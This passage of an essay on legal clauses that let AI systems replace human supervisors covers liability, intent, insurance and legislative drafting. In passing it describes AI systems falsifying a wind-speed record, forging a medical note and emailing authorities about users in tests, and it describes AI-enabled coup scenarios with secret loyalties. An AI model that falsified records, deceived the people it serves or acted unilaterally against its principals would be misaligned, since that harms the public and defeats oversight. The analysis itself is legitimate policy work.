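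The clause could also weaken a duty the firm has always had. After a fatal lifting operation in Singapore, a man named Ong received the highest fine imposed on an individual under the country's workplace safety act. His failures included not appointing a lifting supervisor, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Highest fine imposed on individual under Workplace Safety and Health Act*. Under a clause like the invented one, an employer in Ong's position could answer that charge by pointing to the approved AI system, which would legally count as the supervisor even if it had no way of stopping the load.

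### Crimes that require a guilty mind

Many crimes require a particular state of mind. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, people are generally guilty only if they acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently.

Suppose the crane statute also makes it a crime to *knowingly* enter false information in the record of a lift. The wind gauge reads 60 kilometres an hour, and the AI system writes down 30. The system has made a false entry, but it is debatable whether software can know anything. The site manager saw neither number, so didn't know the entry was false.

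Charging the company may not help. American courts convict companies by attributing to them what their employees did and intended, an approach the Supreme Court upheld in 1909. If no employee knew about the false entry, the court may have no knowledge to attribute to the company. *Superintelligence and Law* imagines a founder who hires AI agents instead of staff, gives them instructions and then leaves them to work without human oversight. If the agents defraud customers, the founder may not have intended the fraud.

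*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that courts could overcome this difficulty. Judges can't read human minds either, so they infer what people knew from the circumstances. A court could treat an AI system as knowing whatever information it received while doing the task, which here includes the gauge reading. It could also consult the system's chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they act, although this doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. Alternatively, a legislature could create offences without a mental element for AI agents. A court would then ask whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

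*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. It separates this question from whether the system is a person, an argument the law firm Jones Walker summarises by writing that attribution "can operate without status".

Either approach could lead a court to find that the AI system knowingly made the false entry. The legislature would still have to decide who is criminally responsible for it. Convicting the site manager would punish a human for something only the machine "knew". Fining the company is easier to justify, because the law already holds companies responsible for what individual employees know, and this company chose to put the system in an employee's place.

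### Penalties and remedies that need a person

The law has controlled companies for centuries, although they have no bodies to imprison. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan attributes this to the people who hold office in them. Roman associations, corporations, Hindu idols and rivers with legal personality have all acted through humans whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". An AI agent can act without going through any identifiable human.

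Under Singapore's workplace safety act, if a company commits an offence, its officers are guilty too unless they prove that they did not consent to it and took proper care to prevent it, according to an extract in the *List of offenders convicted under WSHA 2023*. But a rule like this applies only if the company has committed an offence. In the crane statute, the duty belonged to the supervisor alone, so the directors would not be liable under such a rule.

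Regulators also revoke licences to keep dangerous people out of a job. This can work better with software, because a regulator can withdraw a faulty system from every site on the same day. But unlike an engineer who has been struck off, a withdrawn system could return as a new version, so the regulator would have to decide how much a developer must change before it counts as a new system.

Victims can also lose their remedies. O'Keefe and colleagues describe an American prisoner who needs daily medicine to save their eyesight. The prisoner insults a guard, and the warden retaliates by forging a doctor's note that stops the medicine. Losing the medicine permanently damages the prisoner's sight. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay, since states usually cover such costs for their officials.

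The result changes if an AI system runs the prison and forges the note:

- The prisoner can't sue the system, because the statute applies only to a "person".
- The state has no bill to cover, because the system isn't liable for anything.
- The staff who withheld the medicine believed the note, so they were not deliberately indifferent to the prisoner's needs.
- The state itself is immune from being sued, as some American states largely are.

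O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that the prisoner has no remedy. This may be too strong, because the prisoner might still have a product liability claim against the company that built the system. Even then, the case would be about defective software rather than a violation of the Constitution, and no official would be held responsible.

Investigators also lose a witness when an AI system replaces a human supervisor. A supervisor might remember the site manager shouting to get the load up before lunch, while even an accurate log contains only what its designers decided to record. Investigators could question the AI system, but language models can generate fluent accounts of things that never happened.

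A human supervisor at a building firm can also call the regulator without asking the firm, and many countries protect employees who do. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes did something similar, emailing journalists or the authorities about apparent wrongdoing by its users. But a firm can buy a system that doesn't do this, or block its system from sending messages outside the company.

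### Why a fixed fine loses its force

A legislature could make the firm pay the fine that the supervisor used to pay, but the same fine may then achieve much less. The following example uses invented numbers to show why.

A hypothetical building firm carries out 20,000 lifts a year. In 1,000 of them the wind is too strong, and waiting for it to drop costs the firm $400 each time. One in 500 lifts that go ahead in such wind leads to a conviction and a $50,000 fine. The fine is realistic, since Human Resources Online reports that Singapore's maximum for a first conviction is S$50,000 for several serious safety offences, including failures by competent personnel to perform their duties. A human supervisor at this firm would handle 1,000 lifts a year, 50 in high wind.

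| If every lift goes ahead in high wind | Human supervisor who pays the fines | Firm that pays the fines for its AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Risky lifts a year | 50 | 1,000 |
| Average fines a year | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Money saved by not waiting | Nothing, because the firm keeps it | $400,000 |
| Average result | Loses $5,000 | Gains $300,000 |

Each risky lift adds $100 in expected fines in both cases. The supervisor takes that seriously because a single conviction could cost most of a year's pay and the $400 saving goes to someone else. The firm can expect about two fines a year and budget for them.

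In this example, the fine would have to be more than $200,000 before waiting became cheaper for the firm. Real firms also consider compensation claims, delays after an accident and damage to their reputation, and most don't want to cause a death. But a legislature that moves a fine from an employee to a company without changing the amount is relying on those other pressures to deter violations.

### Holding AI to a reasonable person's standard

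*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes that courts address an AI program's lack of intentions by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law would require a human to have acted knowingly or recklessly, courts would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably.

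Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. An American public figure who sues over a false statement must show that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A chatbot has no intentions, so when one produces a false claim that someone committed a crime, Ayres and Balkin would compare it to a defectively designed product instead of a careless journalist. The court would examine whether the designers had taken reasonable care over training data, filters, testing and warnings.

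They justify this by arguing that the law considers people's state of mind partly to protect their freedom. If an honest mistake could ruin a speaker, people might avoid saying useful things. A program has no freedom to protect and isn't frightened of lawsuits. This is convincing for the program, but the defendants would be people and companies. In criminal law, the proposal could let a court convict a manager of falsifying records when the manager had only set up the software carelessly. The approach therefore suits compensation and company fines much better than prison sentences.

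Ayres and Balkin also argue that people should not be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. That principle would help the passer-by under the crane only if courts hold the firm to the standard of a careful supervisor. If they require the firm only to be a careful buyer of software, the passer-by is worse off than before. Ayres and Balkin rely partly on the rule that principals are liable for their agents' acts, but *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that an AI system can't legally be an agent under the common law, so courts would have to extend the rule by analogy.

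Developers may also argue that they couldn't have foreseen exactly how a system would fail. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* responds that excusing them because the path to the harm was novel or obscure puts the responsibility in the wrong place. The crane example supports this view, because anyone can foresee that a system supervising cranes might misjudge the wind, even if nobody can predict which gust it will misjudge.

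### AI agents with duties of their own

O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "legal actor" for an AI agent that has legal duties without being a legal person, where the law attributes the agent's actions to the agent itself. They see no logical obstacle to an entity having duties but no rights, since infants have rights but almost no duties. They compare an AI agent to a knife that could perceive it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade, which it would seem reasonable to require the knife to do.

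Under the proposal, the law would require developers and users to make sure their AI agents are designed to obey it, at least in high-stakes settings, rather than expecting the agents to fear punishment. Governments already take a similar approach to companies by granting charters only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law. An AI system would be ineligible for certain government jobs, such as running a prison, unless its makers could show that it rigorously follows the law.

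The main objection is that nobody knows how to guarantee this. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) praises the aim but points out that systems trained by deep learning are not code in the usual sense, and that their behaviour can't be reduced to fixed rules. A developer can't simply add a line forbidding fraud. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that making AI systems reliably obey any set of constraints is difficult. Human supervisors aren't reliable either, so an AI system with a much better record might still be worth approving. But good test results would not prove that the system obeys the law when it could break it undetected.

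The proposal also provides no compensation. If the AI warden had a legal duty not to withhold medicine and breached that duty, the prisoner would have a clearer grievance but would still receive no money. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore present their idea as a complement to liability for developers and users.

*Law at the Speed of AI* takes the opposite approach and attaches every obligation to an existing legal person. An AI agent with unclear ownership could not register, and an agent that lost its owner would lose its authority when its credentials expired. Systems that check credentials would reject agents without valid ones, but those agents could still use the rest of the internet.

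### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful, so the passer-by would only have to prove that the AI-supervised lift caused the injury. The law has long applied this rule to people who keep wild animals. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) suggests that courts could draw on cases about animals when an AI system acts with some independence, but it favors treating AI systems as tools and applying ordinary product liability.

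The main objection to strict liability is that it can discourage firms from using the safer option. Suppose human supervisors cause ten accidents where AI systems would cause five, and careful humans could have avoided only four of the ten. A firm with human supervisors pays only for those four, while a firm with AI systems pays for all five. The firm therefore has a reason to keep the humans even though they cause twice as many accidents.

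A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would avoid much of this problem. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, it would make developers of certain AI models strictly liable for some harms to third parties, but only if the model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult human had done it. The passer-by would have to show that a careful supervisor would have stopped the lift, but not that the developer had been careless. This nearly restores the claim the passer-by had against a human supervisor's employer. But the developer would have to pay even if the building firm had pressed the system to work too fast.

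Liability is worth little if the defendant has no money, which is an argument for compulsory insurance. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. An injured cyclist doesn't have to learn how the software works, because companies that can afford experts argue about the defects.

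The objection to insurance is that it weakens the incentive to be careful, because someone else pays for the accident. Insurers can correct this by charging more for riskier systems, but they need accident records to do so, and a new AI system has none. A low policy limit would also leave badly injured people without full compensation, much as a cap on damages does.

Strict liability and insurance don't address misconduct that hurts nobody. If the AI system enters a false wind speed and the load lands safely, there is no victim to sue and nothing for an insurer to pay. A human supervisor who made the same false entry could be fired or prosecuted even if nobody was hurt.

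### The power to refuse an order

Almost everyone whom employers and governments hire will refuse to break the law, though few job descriptions mention this. The Ministry of Manpower's *Do not Bypass or Override Safety Devices of Mobile Cranes* (2019) warned that people in Singapore had been disabling safety devices such as overload limiters. It reminded crane operators, lifting supervisors and others that doing so without authorisation is an offence. A supervisor whose boss wants the limiter switched off therefore has a legal reason to refuse.

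The common law assumes that an agent can refuse an order. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that an agent has to obey only lawful instructions, and can't escape personal liability by pointing out that the principal gave the order. American soldiers also have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders.

The stakes are highest in government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that even dictators have needed soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders. AI systems that can replace those people might be loyal to a single leader. In one of the paper's scenarios, a country hurriedly buys robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. In some circumstances, the robots follow illegal orders that could enable a coup. Even a partly automated army could pose this danger, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions.

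*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slower loss that requires no plot. A government that depends on people to collect taxes, apply laws and police the streets has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. If it replaces them with AI systems one role at a time, each replacement may improve the service, but it also gives the government less reason to care what its citizens will tolerate. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their taxpayers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

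People refuse instructions less often than one might think. In Stanley Milgram's experiment, published in 1963, 26 of 40 participants followed instructions to give what they believed were electric shocks up to the highest level. Mortgage employees signed thousands of affidavits they hadn't checked, and Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches.

It may take only one person to stop an unlawful plan or expose it. Suppose an order needs the cooperation of ten people, and each has a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Ten copies of one AI system are likely to make the same choice, so the chance stays near 20%. The 89% figure is too high for real people, because they influence one another, but they still differ more than copies do.

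The same uniformity would be an advantage if the AI system reliably refused. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that bad AI agents, unlike bad people, are avoidable because developers can choose how to build them. A well-designed system wouldn't have financial or career reasons to obey an order to switch off an overload limiter. Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, and recommends training military ones to refuse orders to break the law. It also suggests that large groups of autonomous weapons should act only when several people approve, which would preserve some opportunity for humans to refuse.

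The person giving the unlawful order may also control the system, which weakens this reply. A site manager can't retrain a human supervisor overnight, but a firm might be able to change an AI supervisor's instructions or replace it with a more obedient one. Forethought also worries about secret loyalties, which a developer could build into a system that still passes its safety tests.

Even an honest developer has to decide how the system should recognise an unlawful order. This is fairly easy for an overload limiter but very hard in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court may each accuse the other of breaking the law. Forethought considers training AI systems to follow a committee's interpretation, but warns that the committee could then stage a coup itself. Its firmest recommendation is to work hard to find difficult cases and test systems on them before anyone relies on the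 systems' judgement.

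## Drafting a clause that keeps the duties in force

A legislature that wants to let AI systems supervise cranes but keep the human supervisor's duties in force must first find those duties. Bryant Walker Smith proposed a similar search, a "legal audit", for cars in *How Governments Can Promote Automated Driving*. Before passing a new law, Smith recommended, governments should identify and analyse every statute and regulation that could obstruct automated driving or apply to it ambiguously. Smith warned that a new law written without regard to the old ones "could confuse as much as clarify".

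### The legal audit

Drafters can audit any role in the same way. They list every provision that names the role or assumes a human fills it, and identify each provision's purpose. Then they decide whether the machine will perform each duty, another person will take it over, something else will replace it, or the legislature will drop it. They write a deeming clause only after making these decisions.

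One of Smith's examples is a New York rule that drivers keep at least one hand on the wheel. The rule exists so that someone controls the car, and it serves no purpose while software is steering. A rule that drivers yield to blind pedestrians still serves its purpose when software drives. The National Academies' *Implications of Connected and Automated Driving Systems, Vol. 2* (2018) points out that a driving system may not recognise such pedestrians, so a legislature should keep the duty and have someone test whether the system can perform it.

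The National Academies' researchers audited the motor vehicle codes of 15 states by reading each one from front to back, and they estimate that they closely examined well over 5,000 provisions. They acknowledge that human error is inevitable in such work and that legislatures sometimes put exceptions in strange places, occasionally on purpose.

Searching for the role's name is a good start but doesn't find everything. The Regulatory Review's *State Laws Neglect the Needs of Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes William Hubbard and Colin Starger's study of 70,000 Maryland laws. They found 303 that needed reform, and another 539 when they examined the use of "driver" and "operator". They concluded that more than 40,000 state laws across the country are unclear or ineffective for automated vehicles. New definitions of the two words would fix over 80% of them, but the rest require policy decisions.

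Because an audit will miss some provisions, the Uniform Law Commission added a catch-all clause to its model act on automated driving. The clause requires courts to interpret the vehicle code to accommodate automated vehicles "in a way that maintains or improves traffic safety". This helps a judge faced with a rule the audit missed, but the judge must still decide who should perform the duty.

### Georgia's rule-by-rule bill

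In February 2017 Georgia legislators introduced HB 248, which mapped existing rules onto automated driving and made the vehicle's manufacturer the sole driver. Smith (2017), in *Georgia and Virginia legislation for automated driving and delivery robots*, called the bill a "thoughtful effort" at an audit, though "not perfect". It never came to a vote because its supporters thought the Senate version had a clearer path. That version, the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 219*, originally had 22 sections, many of which each dealt with a single existing rule. A committee cut it to four sections before it passed.

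| Subject | Bill as introduced | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Driver or operator | The manufacturer | Includes anyone who "causes" the car to move with the system engaged |
| Duties after an injury crash | Satisfied once police and ambulance services learn of the crash through the car's automatic alert | Satisfied if the car stays at the scene and promptly gives police the required information, or its operator does |
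| Children's seat belts | The parent or guardian is responsible | The occupants are responsible |
| Driving off without paying for petrol | Whoever fills the tank must pay | No special rule |
| Abandoned vehicles | An automated vehicle never counts as one | No special rule |

The petrol rule shows why an audit is useful, since few people drafting a law on self-driving cars would think of it unprompted. The original bill also contained mistakes, such as excluding automated vehicles from the definition of an abandoned vehicle even when their driving systems were off. An owner could apparently have left a broken one by the road for a year. Under the uniform act, by contrast, an empty car isn't abandoned merely because nobody is near it, but that protection ends if the car is unregistered, endangers the public or unreasonably obstructs the road.

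Georgia's *Senate Bill 219* (2017), as enacted, improved the crash rule by requiring the car to stay at the scene, but dropped the reference to ambulance services. Its seat-belt rule also works badly when a four-year-old travels alone, because the child would be the only person responsible for the child seat.

Hicks and Ponce (2018) explain in *SB 219* that Google and Uber opposed an approach that favoured traditional car makers. Smith had also suggested that the driver could be the developer of the driving system instead of the vehicle's manufacturer. This was a good reason to change who counted as the driver, but the committee also removed most of the rule-by-rule work, along with mandatory data collection and annual reports. Legislators meant the new definition of "operator" to identify the business that supplies the vehicle, but its wording could equally describe a passenger who taps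 "start ride".

### Functional equivalence

Electronic commerce law has a method for deciding what can replace a paper formality. In 1996 UNCITRAL adopted a model law for countries whose statutes still required paper. Its drafters settled on what UNCITRAL (1999) calls the "functional-equivalent" approach, instead of stretching words such as "writing" to cover computer files. This approach identifies the purposes of a paper requirement and accepts an electronic substitute that meets criteria based on those purposes.

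Under the model law, an electronic message counts as writing if people can access and use the information later. A method of signing must identify the signer, show that the signer approves the contents, and be reliable enough for its purpose. The accompanying guide warns against demanding more security from electronic documents than from paper. Similarly, a legislature shouldn't require an AI crane supervisor to be perfect when human supervisors aren't. In June 2026, UNCITRAL was still building on the model law, merging its electronic commerce texts into one (UNCITRAL, 2026).

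The method depends on which purposes the drafters choose. Jeffrey Stephan's mortgage affidavits would probably have passed the model law's signature test, because they identified him and showed his approval. But he hadn't checked the facts, which the test doesn't require. The model law's signature article leaves a blank where a country can list exceptions.

Drafters also can't use this method to replace everything a human does. If a role exists partly so that a court has someone to punish, software can't serve that purpose, however well it does the work, so the drafters have to name a person or company. UNCITRAL's guide treats a message that a computer generates automatically as coming from the legal entity on whose behalf the computer runs, and warns against reading the model law as giving computers obligations.

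A human may also do something useful that nobody wrote down. Someone auditing the traffic code, for example, would not have found the duty that mattered most in the Cruise crash. Drafters should therefore watch people do the job and study past accidents, as well as read the statute.

### Choices for the drafter

Words such as "for the purposes of this section only" keep a status from applying under laws the drafters did not review, but they may also exclude a law that ought to apply. Georgia's act has a different problem, because it makes a short list of provisions govern automated vehicles "notwithstanding any other provision of law to the contrary". A year later the legislature had to amend the act so that certain consumer protection laws applied to these vehicles, according to LegiScan's *GA HB717* (2018).

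When the law names a responsible entity, victims and prosecutors know whom to pursue, but that entity may have little control over the software. To address this, the uniform act requires the responsible company to take reasonable steps to obey traffic law and also holds it responsible for each violation. A company therefore doesn't break the law merely by deploying a car that is capable of crossing a double yellow line.

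For duties the machine can't perform, the drafters can specify a substitute, such as the message to the police that Georgia requires. This is clearer than leaving a judge to decide what the duty means, but the substitute may serve only part of the duty's original purpose. A human contact can deal with situations the drafters didn't foresee, but the firm has to pay that person a salary. If the firm gives the contact too little time or authority, the contact can also become a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for failures they had little control over.

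Records partly make up for the loss of a human witness. The original Georgia bill required a device that stored the car's speed, location and braking. It also contained a less attractive legal fiction, that anyone who got into a participating car was "deemed to have consented" to having the data collected and distributed. Cameras on a building site raise a similar problem because they also film the workers all day.

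Performance conditions belong in the test for approval. If a clause applies only to a system that "is working properly", the system loses its status when it fails, which is when a court needs to know who was responsible. *Model State Automated Driving Law* (Smith, 2017) would require a company to state before registration that "clear and convincing evidence" supports its belief that the car is reasonably safe. A system can still pass any such test and then fail in conditions nobody tried.

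An expiry date, like the one in Utah's agreement with Doctronic, forces officials to look at the results, but it can arrive before there are any. Georgia required driverless cars to carry two and a half times the usual commercial insurance until the end of 2019, more than five years before Waymo opened its robotaxi service in Atlanta. A better clause would link expiry to how much experience people have with the technology.

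Approval can also end in the middle of a task, when a car can usually pull over but a crane may have a two-tonne load in the air. Under the uniform act, a state that has withdrawn recognition from a company can still treat it as the driver when enforcing traffic rules. The commission's comments also discuss a human who takes control to avoid imminent harm caused by the system. The law may treat the automated driving as continuing until the danger has passed, so that the rescuer isn't blamed. The drawback is that the company remains responsible for a while after it has lost control.

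### The crane clause, redrafted twice

The original crane clause deemed an approved AI system to be the competent person for any lift it supervised. A minimal redraft needs two sentences:

> For the purposes of this section only, an approved AI system may supervise a lift in place of a competent person. The firm carrying out the lift must fulfil every duty of the competent person, through the system or otherwise, and commits the offence if it does not.

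This version no longer pretends that the system is a competent person. A fuller version could read:

1. For the purposes of this section only, an approved AI system that can stop the crane may supervise a lift in place of a competent person.
2. The firm carrying out the lift must fulfil every duty of the competent person, through the system or otherwise, and commits the offence if it does not. The court may set a fine large enough to outweigh what the firm gains by breaking such rules.
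3. If the system supervises less carefully than a competent person would, the firm is liable for any resulting injury as if its own employee had been careless.
4. The firm must name a human contact who is available throughout the lift and can order it to stop. The contact must report injuries, including those that appear later, and answer investigators' questions, but is not responsible for the system's errors.
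5. The firm must keep the system's measurements, its warnings and the instructions it received for six years. Every month an engineer must test the sensors and sign a statement of the results.
6. The firm may use only a system that refuses to continue an unsafe lift or disable a safety device, and that reports any such instruction to the regulator.
7. The regulator may approve a system only if tests show that it stops unsafe lifts at least as reliably as competent people do.
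8. If approval ends or the system fails during a lift, the firm must have the load lowered safely, and its duties continue until then. A person who steps in to prevent harm does not take over those duties.
9. This permission expires two years after approved systems have supervised 100,000 lifts, unless the legislature renews it.

The next table compares how the three versions treat the nine things a human supervisor brought to the job. "Kept" means a person or company must make sure the duty is carried out and has a real incentive to do so. "Weakened" means the machine may do the work, or a victim may have some remedy, but neither is as certain as before.

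| Duty | Original clause | Minimal version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be competent | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Watch the lift | Weakened | Kept | Kept |
| Sign the record | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |
| Stop an unsafe lift | Weakened | Kept | Kept |
| Report an injury | Weakened | Kept | Kept |
| Answer for the offence | Lost | Weakened | Kept |
| Take care not to hurt people | Weakened | Weakened | Kept |
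| Explain an accident | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |
| Refuse an unlawful order | Lost | Lost | Weakened |
| **Number kept** | **1** | **4** | **6** |

The minimal version works surprisingly well because making the firm answerable restores several duties at once. But the fine may be too small to deter a company, and a passer-by would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

Even the full version leaves three duties weaker. The engineer can vouch for the sensors but not for a particular lift, and the contact may not have seen the accident. The firm also chooses which approved system to buy, so it may look for the one least likely to refuse.

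The full version also costs more. A firm that carries out 20,000 lifts a year might have needed 20 human supervisors. If one contact can cover the work of ten supervisors, the firm needs two contacts plus the engineer. But if investigators or courts expect the contact to watch every lift, most of the saving disappears. A small firm with one crane may save nothing.

The regulator would also have to measure how reliably human supervisors stop unsafe lifts, which may require expensive tests. A longer clause gives lawyers more to argue about, since a firm can claim that any duty missing from the list was left out on purpose. If these burdens lead firms to keep using human supervisors when the AI systems are safer, the clause could cause the injuries it was meant to prevent.

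### The case for a shorter law

The Reason Foundation's *Preparing your State Today for the Automated Vehicles of Tomorrow* argues that overly prescriptive motor vehicle codes obstruct automated vehicles. A detailed deeming clause can obstruct later machines in the same way. The original Georgia bill, for example, required each car to carry a device that wirelessly alerted the manufacturer's representative after a crash. A later car that could call an ambulance directly would still have needed the device.

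UNCITRAL favours technology-neutral rules partly because they are meant to accommodate new developments without further legislation. On this view, the legislature should repeal the requirement for a competent person and require the firm to make sure each lift is safe. British regulations already come close to this. Since 1998 they have required a competent person to plan each lifting operation, but the operation itself need only be "appropriately supervised". An AI system could arguably provide that supervision without any deeming clause.

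A general duty is shorter and harder to evade through a technicality. It also lets a firm adopt a better method as soon as one exists. But a small firm may not know what counts as safe until a court decides after an accident. A duty to achieve safe lifts also doesn't cover a false record of a lift that hurt nobody, or an injury that the firm never reports.

The best compromise is probably for the statute to specify the responsible firm, the offence and the required results, and to leave the sensors and test methods to conditions the regulator can revise. Smith similarly recommends giving agencies the authority "to achieve equivalent ends through different means". The duties to keep records and report injuries should stay in the statute, because without them the regulator may never learn that a firm's lifts are unsafe.
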